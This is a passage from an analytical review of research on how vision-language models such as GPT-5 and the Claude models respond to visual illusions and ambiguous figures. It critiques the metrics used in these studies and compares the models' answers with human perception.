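Neither their paper nor its supplement defines strength for each illusion, beyond describing it as graded levels of factors such as size ratio, contrast or orientation. In the released data, strength for the Müller-Lyer lines takes the values 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, then 1.1 to 1.5. These look like ratios of one line's length to the other's, because the missing value, 1.0, would make the lines equal. If so, 0.5 and 1.5 are the large changes and 0.9 and 1.1 the small ones, and a higher number doesn't always mean a bigger difference. Accuracy should then dip in the middle of the range and recover, so a steady fall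 from one end to the other would still need explaining.

The reported numbers also conflict with one another. Sun and colleagues describe a constant gap of about 62 points between GPT-5's two curves, but by the endpoints they report, the gap would shrink from at least 65 points to 25 or fewer. They also report that OpenAI's larger models score 45–55% on altered illusions at strengths of ±0.5. Two such scores out of ten would alone bring GPT-5's average to at least 9%, but its reported average is 4.45%.

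This matters for $R$, because the denominator depends on how hard the altered controls are. A test set with many barely visible changes produces a large drop on controls and a small $R$. A set with only obvious changes does the reverse. The endpoints of the curves give a rough idea of the effect:

| | Altered controls at 70% | Altered controls at 20–25% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $R \approx 3.3$ | $R \approx 1.2$ |
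| Claude Opus 4.1 | $R \approx 2.4$ | $R \approx 0.4$ |

Opus 4.1 would count as a case of memory override at one end of the range of strengths and of limited vision at the other, so its overall value of 1.01 depends on the mix of strengths the researchers chose.

*Psychometric functions*, which psychologists have long fitted to data of this kind, would make better use of graded changes. Such a function gives the probability of answering "different" as the actual difference $d$ grows, for example

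$$P(\text{"different"}\mid d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(d-\theta)/\sigma}},$$

where $\theta$ is the difference at which the model answers "different" half the time and $\sigma$ sets how gradually the curve rises. The value of $\theta$ on controls describes the model's eyesight, and the increase in $\theta$ when the inducers return describes their pull. *Quantifying Semantic Priors vs Visual Evidence in Visual Language Models* takes this approach with a data set called IlluQuant, which varies the resemblance to a known illusion separately from the strength of the visual evidence. Closer resemblance made errors in favour of the expected answer much more likely, and the visual evidence had to be several times stronger to offset even part of the effect. This agrees with Sun and colleagues' broad conclusion and doesn't depend on $R$.

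### What an R near or below 1 can mean

The formula for altered illusions from the previous section shows a more basic problem with the diagnoses. Suppose a model gets every original and every original control right. It registers a fraction $s$ of the changes, and when the figure looks familiar it disregards a fraction $r$ of those. Its accuracy is then $s$ on altered controls and $s(1-r)$ on altered illusions, so

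$$R=\frac{1-s(1-r)}{1-s}.$$

If the model never recalls ($r=0$), $R$ is 1 whatever its eyesight, so the value that Sun and colleagues interpret as competition is also what a model with no recall would produce. If the model always recalls ($r=1$), $R$ is $1/(1-s)$, which is 2 for a model that registers half the changes but only 1.25 for one that registers a fifth of them. A model with poor eyesight therefore can't reach a high $R$, however much it recalls.

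Qwen3-VL-32B may be such a case. On size illusions it scored 94.21% on originals and 2.23% on altered versions, almost as extreme as GPT-5. Its $R$ is low because its accuracy also drops sharply on the controls. Poor eyesight may not explain the low control scores, since telling the model to judge only from the image raised its accuracy on altered size controls from 15.62% to 55.70%. Like Claude 3.5 in the experiment by Shinozaki and colleagues, it seems to have called plain, unequal shapes equal even when it could detect the difference. Sun and colleagues diagnose it differently from Opus 4.1, although the two models have similar $R$ values of 0.96 and 1.01.

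Under the simple formula, $R$ cannot fall below 1. A value below 1 requires the inducers to lower accuracy on the originals too, which means that the model stops calling equal targets equal. People also stop calling them equal when an illusion works on them.

The clearest example is Haiku 4.5, which judged equal sizes and lengths correctly 90.91% of the time without inducers and 26.45% of the time with them. Sun and colleagues describe Haiku as "perception-first", relying more on the current image than on memory, because it did well on altered illusions. But a model that answers "different" to every illusion would also do well on altered ones. In the Ebbinghaus figure, Haiku got 96% of the altered images right and none of the originals, so its answers didn't distinguish equal discs from unequal ones.

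The overall results point the same way, though less cleanly. Let $k$ be the share of altered images on which a model contradicts itself. The difference between how often it consistently calls equal targets equal and how often it consistently calls unequal targets equal is then

$$G = A_{\text{original}}+A_{\text{altered}}-1+k.$$

For Haiku, $G$ is at least 45 points on the controls and $k$ minus about 4 points on the illusions. Sun and colleagues report that Haiku contradicted itself 11–14% of the time in one analysis and 31% in another. If either rate holds for the altered illusions, $G$ is between about 7 and 28 points there. The inducers evidently made it much harder for Haiku to tell equal from unequal targets. For GPT-5, $G$ is at least 49 points on the controls and $k$ minus 4 on the illusions. Both models lost much of their sensitivity to the actual difference, but GPT-5 mostly answered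 "equal", while Haiku's answers were divided.

A percept-like computation could explain why Haiku called equal targets different, but so could recall of how the illusion looks or a tendency to call targets unequal in busier pictures. VI-Probe cannot distinguish these explanations because its questions cover only whether the targets are equal, not which one is larger.

Such cases are easy to miss because the absolute value in $R$ hides the direction of the change in accuracy. For size illusions alone, Haiku's $R$ is about 3.6, higher than GPT-5's 2.4, but its accuracy moved in the opposite direction. Sun and colleagues report that the older GPT-4o-mini scored 19.83% on originals and 66.94% on altered illusions, with an $R$ of 1.15. A reader who saw only that ratio would mistake the result for mild recall of the textbook answer.

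### One illusion at a time

The supplement gives separate results for the Müller-Lyer and Ebbinghaus figures, and these are more informative than the averages over all 27 illusions. For the Müller-Lyer lines, they are:

| Model | Original | Altered | Original control | Altered control | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 1% | 100% | 55% | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 3% | 100% | 88% | 8 |
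| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 1% | 100% | 94% | 16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 61% | 100% | 99% | about 5, reversed |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100% | 99% | 100% | 32% | 0.01 |

Sonnet 4.5 detected 94% of the differences between bare lines, but only 1% once the lines had fins. This is better evidence of recall than the overall averages. Poor eyesight can't explain the drop, because the lines were the same lengths in both cases. A human-like illusion is also unlikely, because fins can make unequal lines look equal only if the actual difference is the right size and in the right direction to cancel their effect. If strength is a ratio of lengths, the ten changes run in both directions and up to half the length of the line, so they could not all cancel the fins' effect. Fins might still make it harder for the model to find where a line ends, but Qwen3-VL-235B handled the same fins almost perfectly.

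Opus 4.1 behaved like Sonnet on this figure, and on the Ebbinghaus discs it scored 80% on altered controls and 0% on altered illusions. Perception and memory do not seem to influence its answers equally in either case. Its overall $R$ of 1.01 seems to average illusions where recall almost completely determines the answer with others where something else happens. Sun and colleagues are right that the same error has several causes, but those causes vary between illusions for one model as well as between models, so a single label such as "memory override" is too coarse for a whole model.

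The ratio can be badly misleading. Qwen3-VL-235B was right about nearly every Müller-Lyer figure, original or altered, yet its $R$ of 0.01 would class it as having extremely weak vision. According to the supplement, it may have relied on the geometry of the whole figure, but it is unclear why it did so much worse on bare lines. With the Ebbinghaus discs, it got every original right and every altered version wrong. The samples are also small, with only 11 originals and 110 altered versions of each of these two figures.

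### Do stronger models recall more?

Sun and colleagues conclude that more capable models rely more on memory. Two model families fit this pattern, with $R$ rising from 0.12 for GPT-5 Nano to 1.24 for GPT-5 Mini and 1.97 for GPT-5, and from 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 1.30 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In Anthropic's family, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 tie, both well above Haiku 4.5. But the largest Qwen3-VL model has a lower $R$ (0.81) than the 32B version (0.96), and older models show the opposite trend on size illusions. There, $R$ is higher for Claude 3.5 Haiku (1.45) than for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1.28), and higher for GPT-4o-mini than for GPT-4o (1.04).

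Some of the apparent trend is arithmetic, because the maximum possible $R$ is higher for models with better eyesight. A fairer comparison uses the share of detectable changes that a model disregarded, $r = 1 - A_{\text{altered}}/A_{\text{altered control}}$. This share is 91% for GPT-5, 70% for GPT-5 Mini and 28% for GPT-5 Nano, so the trend still holds within OpenAI's family. However, a preference for answering "different" also lowers $r$, and Nano may have had one, since it got only 56% of the original controls right, where the targets are equal and there are no inducers.

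Stronger models may recall more because a model must recognise a figure before it can give the textbook answer, and more capable models probably recognise more figures. They should also be better at seeing that the lines differ, though, and either ability could improve faster. Of the two extremes in OpenAI's family, GPT-5 was more accurate on original controls, but it still gave the textbook answer to almost every altered illusion.

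Evidence on later models is thinner. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, tested models from Google's Gemini Flash family, mainly Gemini 3 Flash Preview, on VI-Probe images from the same competition. Without tools, accuracy was nearly perfect on originals and well below chance on altered images, a pattern similar to GPT-5's. Wang and Wang suspect that because almost every picture of an illusion in the training data shows a genuine one, a model learns that anything resembling the Ebbinghaus figure has equal discs. They doubt that human-like perception is the main cause, because the errors all go in one direction. That argument fits the models they tested but would not apply to Haiku 4.5, which often erred in the other direction.

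Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, report that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 62.75% on 63 images when asked the question without any special preparation. They don't separate results for original and altered illusions, so the score could reflect moderate recall, moderate eyesight or a mixture. Neither competition entry included matched controls. Watanabe's October 2026 tests of Claude Sonnet 5.5 can't separate recall from eyesight either, because they never combined inducers with a real difference. It is unclear whether the trend that Sun and colleagues found within some model families in 2025 continued into 2026.

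## Whether models report how an illusion looks to people

When someone describing the checker shadow illusion mentions "the darker square", another person knows which square they mean, even though the two squares have identical pixels. A vision-language model that only compared pixels would have no basis for choosing. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether models and people could communicate in such cases, so they counted an answer as a success if it matched how the illusion looks to people. Sun and colleagues would count the same answer as an error in VI-Probe.

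### Low agreement in 2023

Zhang and colleagues tested twelve versions of four models (OFA, Unified-IO, LLaVA and InstructBLIP) on 100 images derived from 16 original colour and size illusions. The researchers supplied the human answers themselves and tested no other viewers.

In one task, a model compared two objects in a plain picture and then compared the same objects with inducers around them. People should answer "same" and then "different". The models gave that pair of answers 15.6% of the time on average, and said "same" twice 35.4% of the time. In the remaining 49% of cases, they failed on the plain picture or gave an unusable answer, so about half of the data can't be used to study illusions.

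In two other tasks, models had to choose which object fits a description, such as the ball that looks blue, or which description fits an object. Each image had a flipped copy that swapped the right answer, and a model scored only if it agreed with people on both. The best scores were 14.0% and 11.2%. Random guessing would score 25% and always answering "left" would score 0%, so the models probably often repeated one answer regardless of the image. The low scores also don't show that the models saw the images accurately, because a model that detected that the balls were identical would have had no correct option to choose.

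Models matched human perception more often when they drew a box around an object than when they answered questions. OFA and Unified-IO can both draw boxes, and the largest Unified-IO model boxed the object that people would choose, in both copies, 44.5% of the time. Picking between the two objects at random would give 25%, so the inducers influenced its output. Zhang and colleagues could not explain the gap between drawing boxes and answering questions. They also measured OFA's attention, the weights that set how much each part of an image contributes as the model processes a phrase. Larger versions of OFA gave more weight to the object that people would say fits the phrase when the inducers were present, and nearly equal weight to the two objects when they were absent.

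Answers also varied with model size in the other tasks. In the same-or-different task, the smallest Unified-IO model gave 33 human-like pairs of answers and 221 pairs of "same", while the largest gave 142 and 34. Across OFA and Unified-IO, human-like answers became more common with size in all eight comparisons, but each comparison includes just four models, and only three of the eight trends are significant at the 5% level. In LLaVA, human-like answers became slightly less common with size.

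Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at picking up patterns in data that people produced. Those data could be images, whose statistics might lead to something like a human percept, or sentences about how illusions look.

### Networks that learned from images alone

Networks trained without any text can't have learned such sentences. Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2018), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Deceived by Visual Illusions*, trained three networks, each with a single hidden layer of eight filters, on photographs. One removed noise, one removed blur, and one corrected the colour of the lighting.

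The researchers then fed each network five classic brightness illusions and looked at the pictures it produced. They counted an illusion as reproduced if, of two equal grey patches, the one that looks lighter to people came out lighter. This happened in 11 of the 15 combinations of network and greyscale figure, and in two others the patches shifted the opposite way. Making the pattern finer strengthens most such illusions for people but weakened them in the noise-removal network, and changing a network's layers could abolish or reverse an effect. A follow-up from the same group, *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), concluded that the networks' illusions might differ significantly in nature from human ones.

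The match with human perception was closer for a motion illusion. In *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction* (2018), Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues trained a network called PredNet to predict the next frame of videos from cameras that visitors to Disney World wore on their caps. They then gave it twenty copies of a still picture, the rotating snakes, and had it predict the frames that followed. The predicted frames contained a slight rotation in the direction that people see. They contained almost no movement for a control picture that had the same shapes and colours in a different order and looks still to people. The rotation appeared only after about 400,000 training frames, and the network had not been trained on illusions or captions. Nautilus has since reported a similar result from the same Japanese institute for Benham's top, a black-and-white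 disc on which people see colours when it spins.

Most other networks that process motion do not behave this way. In *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?*, Rosario, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested programs that estimate movement between frames on the rotating snakes illusion. Only one, with a design based on human vision, produced motion like the motion people see, and it needed simulated eye movements to do so.

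In October 2026 the press reported another failure, under headlines such as Neuroscience News' *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026). The underlying paper, *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks encode object position* (Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues, 2026), comes from York University in Toronto and concerns the motion aftereffect, in which a still object looks shifted to the left after someone has watched stripes drift right for a while. To the 22 people tested, objects looked shifted 0.20° of visual angle to the left after rightward drift and 0.13° to the right after leftward drift.

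The researchers also recorded from macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a brain area important for recognising objects, and trained a decoder to read an object's position from the neurons' activity. After rightward drift, the decoded position moved 0.71° left. After leftward drift, it moved right, but too little to be statistically reliable. The gap in position between the two drift conditions was 0.33° in people, 0.84° in the macaque recordings, and at most about 0.02° in any of the seven artificial networks compared.

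Five of those networks process each image separately and keep nothing from the previous one, so they could not have shown an aftereffect on their own. The researchers added simulated neural fatigue to them, which degraded the position readings but didn't shift them. SlowFast, which processes video, and ConvRNN, which has feedback connections, can both carry information from the stripes to the object, so their failures are more informative. None of the seven is a vision-language model, so we can't infer from this result how Claude or GPT would answer a question about an illusion in a still picture.

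These experiments show that, even without text, inducers can shift a network's representation of a target. Whether they do, and in which direction, depends on what the network was trained for. We therefore can't assume that a vision-language model's image encoder contains something like a human illusion, though it might.

### Colour illusions that no textbook contains

Mao, Tang and Suhr (2024), in *Evaluating Model Perception of Color Illusions in Photorealistic Scenes*, made new illusions to keep models from relying on recall of familiar ones. For most of their 19,000 images, a program drew a simple pattern and an image generator turned it into a realistic scene. One shows a baseball player in front of a wall with two patches that are the same colour but look different. Other images are photographs with a colour filter, such as one of an athlete whose uniform looks red although no pixel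 in it is red. Five people from a pool of 241 judged each image, which counted as an illusion only if it deceived most of them. Half of the final images contain no illusion.

GPT-4o and Gemini could barely compare two shades even in images without an illusion, so Mao and colleagues worked mainly with open models. They first trained these models on images without illusions until they were over 75% accurate on them. The trained models were much less accurate on illusions. The larger versions of OFA and Unified-IO gave answers that matched the illusion more often than the smaller ones did, as in Zhang and colleagues' study, even though the question was about pixel values.

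Surprisingly, LLaVA-1.5 gave the illusion answer on contrast illusions slightly less often when asked about human perception (37.4%) than when asked about pixel values (41.2%). If it had distinguished the two questions, the figure for human perception should have been much higher. Its training images were paired with the two wordings at random and contained no illusions, so the right answer was the same for both. LLaVA may therefore have learned to ignore the wording.

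Mao and colleagues then trained LLaVA on illusions, pairing questions about the pixels with the pixel answer and questions about perception with the illusion answer. After training, it gave the matching answer to 83.9% of pixel questions about contrast and 79.0% of perception questions. A model can therefore learn from labelled examples what people say they see, and its answers then look much like those of a model with a human-like percept.

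The effects also appeared in several image-only networks. These networks learned to identify the darker of two rectangles with over 95% accuracy on plain test images, but did worse on illusions. In all their training images, the rectangle with darker pixels also looked darker to people, so a network could succeed by comparing the rectangles alone or by also using the background. The drop in accuracy on illusions suggests that the background had at least some influence.

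### Eight ways to ask about one picture

Eiji Watanabe, who led the PredNet study, brought many of these ideas together in 2026. He wanted to see whether a model's illusion answers depend on the picture, on the question, or on what the model has just been told. Shinozaki and colleagues had already asked separately about actual and apparent features. Watanabe extended this to eight prompts, which he calls an instruction ladder. For Müller-Lyer lines whose fins favour the top line, they run as follows:

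| Rung | Information in the prompt | Question |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | The bottom line is slightly longer (false) | Which looks longer? |
| 0 | None | Which looks longer? |
| 1 | A warning not to be fooled by appearances | Which looks longer? |
| 2 | None | Which is actually longer? |
| 3 | This is an illusion | Which looks longer? |
| 4 | This is an illusion of length | Which looks longer? |
| 5 | This is the Müller-Lyer illusion | Which looks longer? |
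| 6 | The lines are the same length (true) | Which looks longer? |

His program drew 25 illusions in three conditions: the original, a reversed version, and a control without the inducers. It made four drawings of each illusion in each condition, varying the colours, sizes and positions, for a total of 300 images. Each of the eight rungs had three paraphrases, and he put every combination to the model 16 times, which gives 300 × 8 × 3 × 16 = 115,200 answers. In October 2026 he tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with thinking mode on and off, for a total of 460,800 answers.

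Thirteen of the illusions ask the model to choose between two sides or directions, and for these he uses $D$, the share of side answers that name the side the illusion favours. If a model says "top" for 100 original Müller-Lyer figures and for 100 reversed ones, only the first 100 are illusion answers, so

$$D=\frac{100+0}{(100+0)+(0+100)}=0.5.$$

A model that answers "top" for the originals and "bottom" for the reversed figures gets $200/200=1$. If a model follows the fins in a fraction $f$ of its answers and otherwise answers "top", then $D=(1+f)/2$, so a value of 0.85 would mean that it follows the fins 70% of the time. $D$ ignores the answer "same", so a model that nearly always answers "same" can still have a $D$ of 1. Interpreting $D$ therefore also requires knowing how often the model names a side.

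The other twelve illusions have yes/no questions, such as whether a pattern seems to move. Swapping the inducers doesn't change the expected answer to these, so $D$ won't work. Watanabe compares them with the controls instead:

$$\Delta = p(\text{illusion answer}\mid\text{original or reversed})-p(\text{illusion answer}\mid\text{control}).$$

If a model answers that the pattern moves for 95% of the illusions and 95% of the controls, $\Delta$ is 0, and the high rate of illusion answers is not evidence of an illusion. He calls an effect stimulus-driven if the 95% confidence interval for $D$ lies above 0.5 (with at least 10% side answers) or the interval for $\Delta$ lies above 0.

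### What Sonnet and Haiku answered

Both models almost stopped giving illusion answers when asked for the physical fact, but they gave them again when asked how the picture looks, even when the prompt had just stated that fact.

| Setting | Illusion answers, physical question | Illusion answers after the truth | $D$, neutral question | $D$ after the truth | Stimulus-driven after the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
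| Haiku 5.5, thinking off | 13% | 71% | 0.54 | 0.55 | 6 of 25 |
| Haiku 5.5, thinking on | 3% | 81% | 0.79 | 0.77 | 14 of 25 |
| Sonnet 5.5, thinking off | 0.4% | 89% | 0.72 | 0.81 | 13 of 25 |
| Sonnet 5.5, thinking on | 0.6% | 87% | 0.81 | 0.85 | 16 of 25 |

(The two values of $D$ for Sonnet without thinking are averages of Watanabe's results for the 13 separate figures.)

The share of illusion answers isn't enough to tell whether a model reports how an illusion looks to people. Haiku without thinking gave the illusion answer 71% of the time after the truth had been stated, but when it had to name a side, its choice hardly depended on the inducers. The wording on that rung ("Even so, which line looks longer?") strongly encourages a model to name a side, as Haiku did.

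Sonnet's average was 0.85, but few of the individual figures scored close to that. For eight of the thirteen, including the Müller-Lyer lines, the Ebbinghaus discs and the checker shadow, its $D$ after the truth was 0.98 or higher. For three, including the well-known Ponzo illusion, it was about 0.5, which means no effect. The Ponzo drawings may be partly responsible, since fewer than a third of Shinozaki and colleagues' participants saw a difference in their version. Watanabe didn't test his images on people and took the expected direction from the literature, so he can't say whether his Ponzo figures produce the illusion.

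The yes/no figures gave a weaker result. Sonnet with thinking had an average $\Delta$ of 0.33 after the truth (confidence interval 0.08 to 0.57), and $\Delta$ again varied greatly between figures. It was 0.89 for the Hering illusion, in which straight parallel lines seem to bend where they cross a fan of radiating lines, and 0 for the Ouchi pattern, in which a patch of small blocks seems to slide over its background.

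Models also reported the illusion in the controls for five figures: the Ouchi pattern, the Kanizsa triangle, the Fraser spiral, the Pinna-Brelstaff rings, which seem to turn as a viewer moves closer, and, for Haiku only, the rotating snakes. Sonnet reported a triangle more often in the Kanizsa controls than in the real illusion. The Fraser spiral consists of separate circles that look like a spiral because their strands are twisted. Without the twist, people see circles, but both models still reported a spiral nearly every time. For the snakes, Haiku nearly always reported rotation in the same direction, whichever way the colours ran. These answers look like recall, which is also Watanabe's interpretation and fits Ullman's earlier experiments.

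$\Delta$ protects against recall only if the control still resembles the famous figure. Without its fan, the Hering illusion is two parallel lines, which few people would recognise as an illusion. A model relying only on recall would then answer "bent" for the illusion and "straight" for the control, giving a $\Delta$ of 1. The figures with high values of $\Delta$ may simply be the ones whose controls no longer look familiar.

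On rung −1, which states a false fact, the models were told that the bottom line was longer but still mostly named the top line when the fins favoured it ($D$ between 0.81 and 0.87). When Sonnet named a side on control images without fins, it chose the stated side about 84% of the time, so the illusion does seem to have outweighed a suggestion that Sonnet would otherwise follow. Haiku without thinking named the side opposite to the stated one 69% of the time on the controls. Since the false statement always points away from the illusion, this habit alone would raise Haiku's $D$ well above 0.5. Reversing the figure doesn't correct for it, because the false statement reverses as well.

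### A human-like percept or a learned description

Watanabe gives several reasons to think the answers are not only remembered. The drawings were new, the answers followed the inducers when he reversed them, and the models could detect a real difference of 10%. He also notes that the models kept giving illusion answers after being told the truth, much as a person still sees the illusion after measuring the lines. He does not claim to have settled the matter, which remains open.

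A new drawing of the Müller-Lyer figure is still recognisable as one, whatever its colours. Reversing the figure rules out a memorized word like "top" but not a memorized rule about outward fins. If a model still says that one line looks longer after being told the lines are equal, that is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a textbook would say "The lines are the same length, but the top one looks longer." The prompt on rung 6 contains the first half of that sentence, and the model has to supply the second.

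The warning on rung 1 is harder to reconcile with a human-like percept. It reduced illusion answers, most strongly in thinking mode, although the question still asked how the picture looks. If stating that the lines are equal doesn't change how they look, a vague warning shouldn't either. The warning most likely made the models treat the question as one about the physical facts. People might do the same, which is another reason human data would be useful.

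The results with thinking on are suggestive but ambiguous. Haiku's $D$ for the neutral question rose from 0.54 to 0.79 on the same pictures, perhaps because it used the extra text to identify the figure and work out what people would say. But thinking also made Haiku better at detecting real 10% differences, so it may have helped Haiku use what was in the image. Sonnet's answers about the rotating snakes are ambiguous in the same way. Its $D$ for the neutral question rose from 0.61 to 0.99 with thinking, as if it had reasoned out the direction, but it reached 0.94 without thinking when the prompt stated the truth.

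Some answers don't fit either account well. Haiku without thinking had a $D$ of 0.00 for colour contrast and 0.05 for the Delboeuf illusion (equal discs inside rings of different sizes) on the neutral question. Its answers depended strongly on the inducers, but in the opposite direction to human vision. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar "reverse illusion" in the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, which in a few trials explained that the Ebbinghaus dot among *larger* circles looked larger. The paper treats this as strong evidence that the surroundings drove the choice. But a model could write the same thing if it recalled the explanation imperfectly and reversed it. However, Gomez-Villa and colleagues' networks also reversed some illusions, and they had no explanations to recall.

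In the scintillating grid, people see dark dots flicker at the crossings of grey lines. Although the figure and its description are well known, the models almost never gave the illusion answer to the neutral question. This result fits neither the view that models respond to illusions as people do nor the view that they repeat what people say about them.

### Why "same" was always the right answer

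Sonnet 5.5 almost never gave the illusion answer to the physical question, but this does not show that it can ignore the inducers and measure the lines. The targets were physically equal in every illusion that asked for a comparison, original or reversed, so "same" was always correct. A model could also give that answer by recognising the figure and recalling the textbook fact. The targets differed only in control images, which lacked the inducers that make the figure familiar.

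This leaves open two possibilities. A model might compare the lines accurately in every picture and also have a human-like impression of how they look. Or it might be able to compare plain lines but, when it recognises a Müller-Lyer figure, rely on textbook knowledge for both the lines' actual lengths and how they look to people.

| Image and question | Model that compares and has an impression | Model that uses textbook knowledge | Sonnet 5.5 |
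|---|---|---|---|
| Equal lines with fins, "Which is actually longer?" | same | same | almost always no illusion answer |
| Equal lines with fins, "Which looks longer?" | side the fins favour | side the fins favour | side the fins favour |
| Lines 10% apart without fins, "Which looks longer?" | longer line | longer line | longer line |
| Lines 10% apart with fins, "Which is actually longer?" | longer line | same | not tested |

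Only the last row distinguishes the two models, so Watanabe's results do not contradict VI-Probe. In VI-Probe, the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 could compare bare lines but called nearly all unequal Müller-Lyer lines equal. Sonnet 5.5 may or may not still have this problem, and these images would give the same results either way.

The third row has a smaller gap. The accuracy Watanabe reports for real differences comes from the question about appearance, not the one about the physical fact. The two questions should have the same answer for plain lines, but in Shinozaki and colleagues' test, Claude 3.5 often detected a difference between plain discs and then said they were actually the same. If Sonnet 5.5 did the same, it too would give almost no illusion answers to physical questions. Watanabe also asked the physical question about these images and released every response, so anyone can check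 this without rerunning the models.

Filling the last row would take new images, which his drawing program could produce with modest changes. In the most useful ones, the line that the fins make look longer would actually be shorter, by 5%, 10%, 20% and so on. As the real difference grows, it should eventually outweigh the effect of the fins, and people should begin to say that the other line looks longer. A model that perceives the lines as people do should switch at about the same point, whereas a model that applies the rule about outward fins regardless of length would keep naming the shorter line however short it became.

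## Ambiguous figures: which reading a model reports

Both readings of an ambiguous figure such as the duck-rabbit are valid, so researchers ask which one a model reports, what makes it report the other, and whether it ever mentions both.

### What people do

People usually see the duck-rabbit as a duck or a rabbit, not both at once, and if they keep looking, it switches between the two. The Necker cube, a wireframe drawing of a cube, also switches. The drawing doesn't show which of two square faces is in front, so people seem to be looking at the cube from above at one moment and from below the next.

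*Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images* (Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch, 2024) describes two kinds of explanation for why people switch between readings. The first is based on the visual system. The neurons behind one reading may tire until the other takes over, or random brain activity may cause the switch. The second is based on attention and motivation, since people have some control over which reading they see. Past experience may influence which reading they see first, for example if they have mostly seen cubes from above.

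Turning the duck-rabbit slightly or looking at a different part of it can change what people see. Context matters too. For example, people are more likely to see a rabbit at Easter. Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, add that what someone saw last time can affect what they see next, even after a pause. They also cite work on two identical duck-rabbits placed side by side. Many people can't at first see one as a duck and the other as a rabbit, but the phrase "duck eats rabbit" helps them do so.

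### The first broad test

Panagopoulou and colleagues collected 29 ambiguous images and made 121 variants of each by changing its brightness, tint, resolution or rotation, which gave 3,509 pictures. They tested twelve models from six families. Three were versions of CLIP, which only scores how well a caption matches an image. The other nine, including LLaVA-1.5 and BLIP-2, write text.

For their main results, they did not wait for a model to name a reading. They supplied a label for each reading and calculated the model's loss on it, which is high when the label is an improbable description of the picture. From the losses $L_A$ and $L_B$ they obtained a preference:

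$$P(A)=\frac{e^{-L_A}}{e^{-L_A}+e^{-L_B}}.$$

If the loss were 2 for "two faces" and 3 for "a vase", the preference for faces would be 73%. The two preferences always add up to 100%, even if the model would never have mentioned faces or a vase on its own.

Most models clearly preferred one reading of each original image, although the Idefics models and the larger LLaVA-1.5 were more balanced. The averages over all twelve models show weaker preferences because the models often preferred different readings. The table lists some of these averages and how often three human annotators saw the same reading first.

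| Figure and reading | Models, original labels | Models, synonyms as labels | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin vase: two faces | 64% | 69% | 89% |
| Necker cube: seen from above | 62% | 54% | 11% |
| Duck-rabbit: duck | 61% | 81% | 89% |
| Young-old woman: young woman | 51% | 78% | 100% |
| Grimace-beggar: grimacing face | 26% | 94% | 0% |

Across the twelve kinds of figure, replacing the labels with synonyms shifted the models' average preference by a mean of 18 points. The biggest shift came from replacing "beggar" with "panhandler" for a drawing that looks like a grimacing face or a beggar. Panagopoulou and colleagues suggest that the rarer word made that label less probable, in which case the shift reflects the scoring method as much as the models' reading of the picture. The result is also doubtful because they write that ten of the twelve models preferred the face under the original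 labels, which would put the average preference for the face above 41%, but they report 26%. Without this drawing, the mean shift is still 13 points.

Changing the prompt had less effect on the averages. Across seven prompts, including "A photo of" and "What do you see?", the averages changed by only about 2 points, but some individual models' results changed much more.

The language model seems to strongly influence which reading a vision-language model prefers. Two versions of BLIP-2 trained on the same images and captions, but built on different language models, had preferences that correlated at only 0.41 or 0.52, depending on model size. BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, both built on the language model Flan-T5, correlated at 0.96, though InstructBLIP is derived from BLIP-2, so the two share more than a language model. Most models kept similar preferences even when strong tints or extreme brightness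 reduced the picture to a single colour, so those preferences must come from a language prior.

Ordinary changes in brightness, tint and resolution had little effect on most models. Panagopoulou and colleagues count this as a difference from people, on the theory that subtle cues in an image trigger switching between readings. This is weak evidence, because a green tint doesn't make the duck-rabbit look more like either animal. Rotation does change which animal the drawing resembles, and it had a much larger effect. Most models' readings of the Rubin vase and the duck-rabbit changed in similar ways as the image turned.

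The comparison with people is also weak for most of the figures. Three students supplied all the human answers in the table, and the 11% for the Necker cube probably represents one answer out of nine. A better comparison uses eight versions of the Rubin vase that other researchers had shown to 70 people. Those people favoured the faces when the two profiles differed, and the vase when the faces merged into a continuous background. Models strongly favoured the faces when the profiles differed, but also when they matched, and showed no preference for the vase when the faces merged into the background. They apparently preferred faces without responding to the features that influenced people's answers.

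When the researchers asked only for a description, most models gave one reading or neither. Every model that described the duck-rabbit chose the duck or a bird. One version of BLIP-2 did give both readings of the raven-bear, a round black-and-white design, which it described as "a crow and a bear in a circle".

### New duck-rabbits

The duck-rabbit is famous enough for a model to have learned about it from text. Takatsuki and colleagues tested nine small open models, and none identified it as an illusion when asked for a description. The researchers still wanted figures that no model could have seen in training, so they used the Visual Anagrams technique to produce pictures that show a different subject when turned.

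The technique uses a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step to match a description. At each step, the software estimates what to remove to make the upright picture look like a duck's head, and what to remove to make it look like a rabbit's head when turned by 90°. It then combines the two estimates. Takatsuki and colleagues made 100 pictures this way and kept the 50 that GPT-5 nano reliably called a duck at one angle and a rabbit at the other. They did not have people check the pictures, so "ambiguous" here means ambiguous to models.

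Their standard request was "List every animal in the image, each in one word", and they started each model's answer with "I see a". They then compared the probabilities that the next word would name a duck or a rabbit. Five of the models belong to the LLaVA family and share an image encoder. The other four are Qwen2-VL-7B, SmolVLM, IDEFICS2-8B and InstructBLIP.

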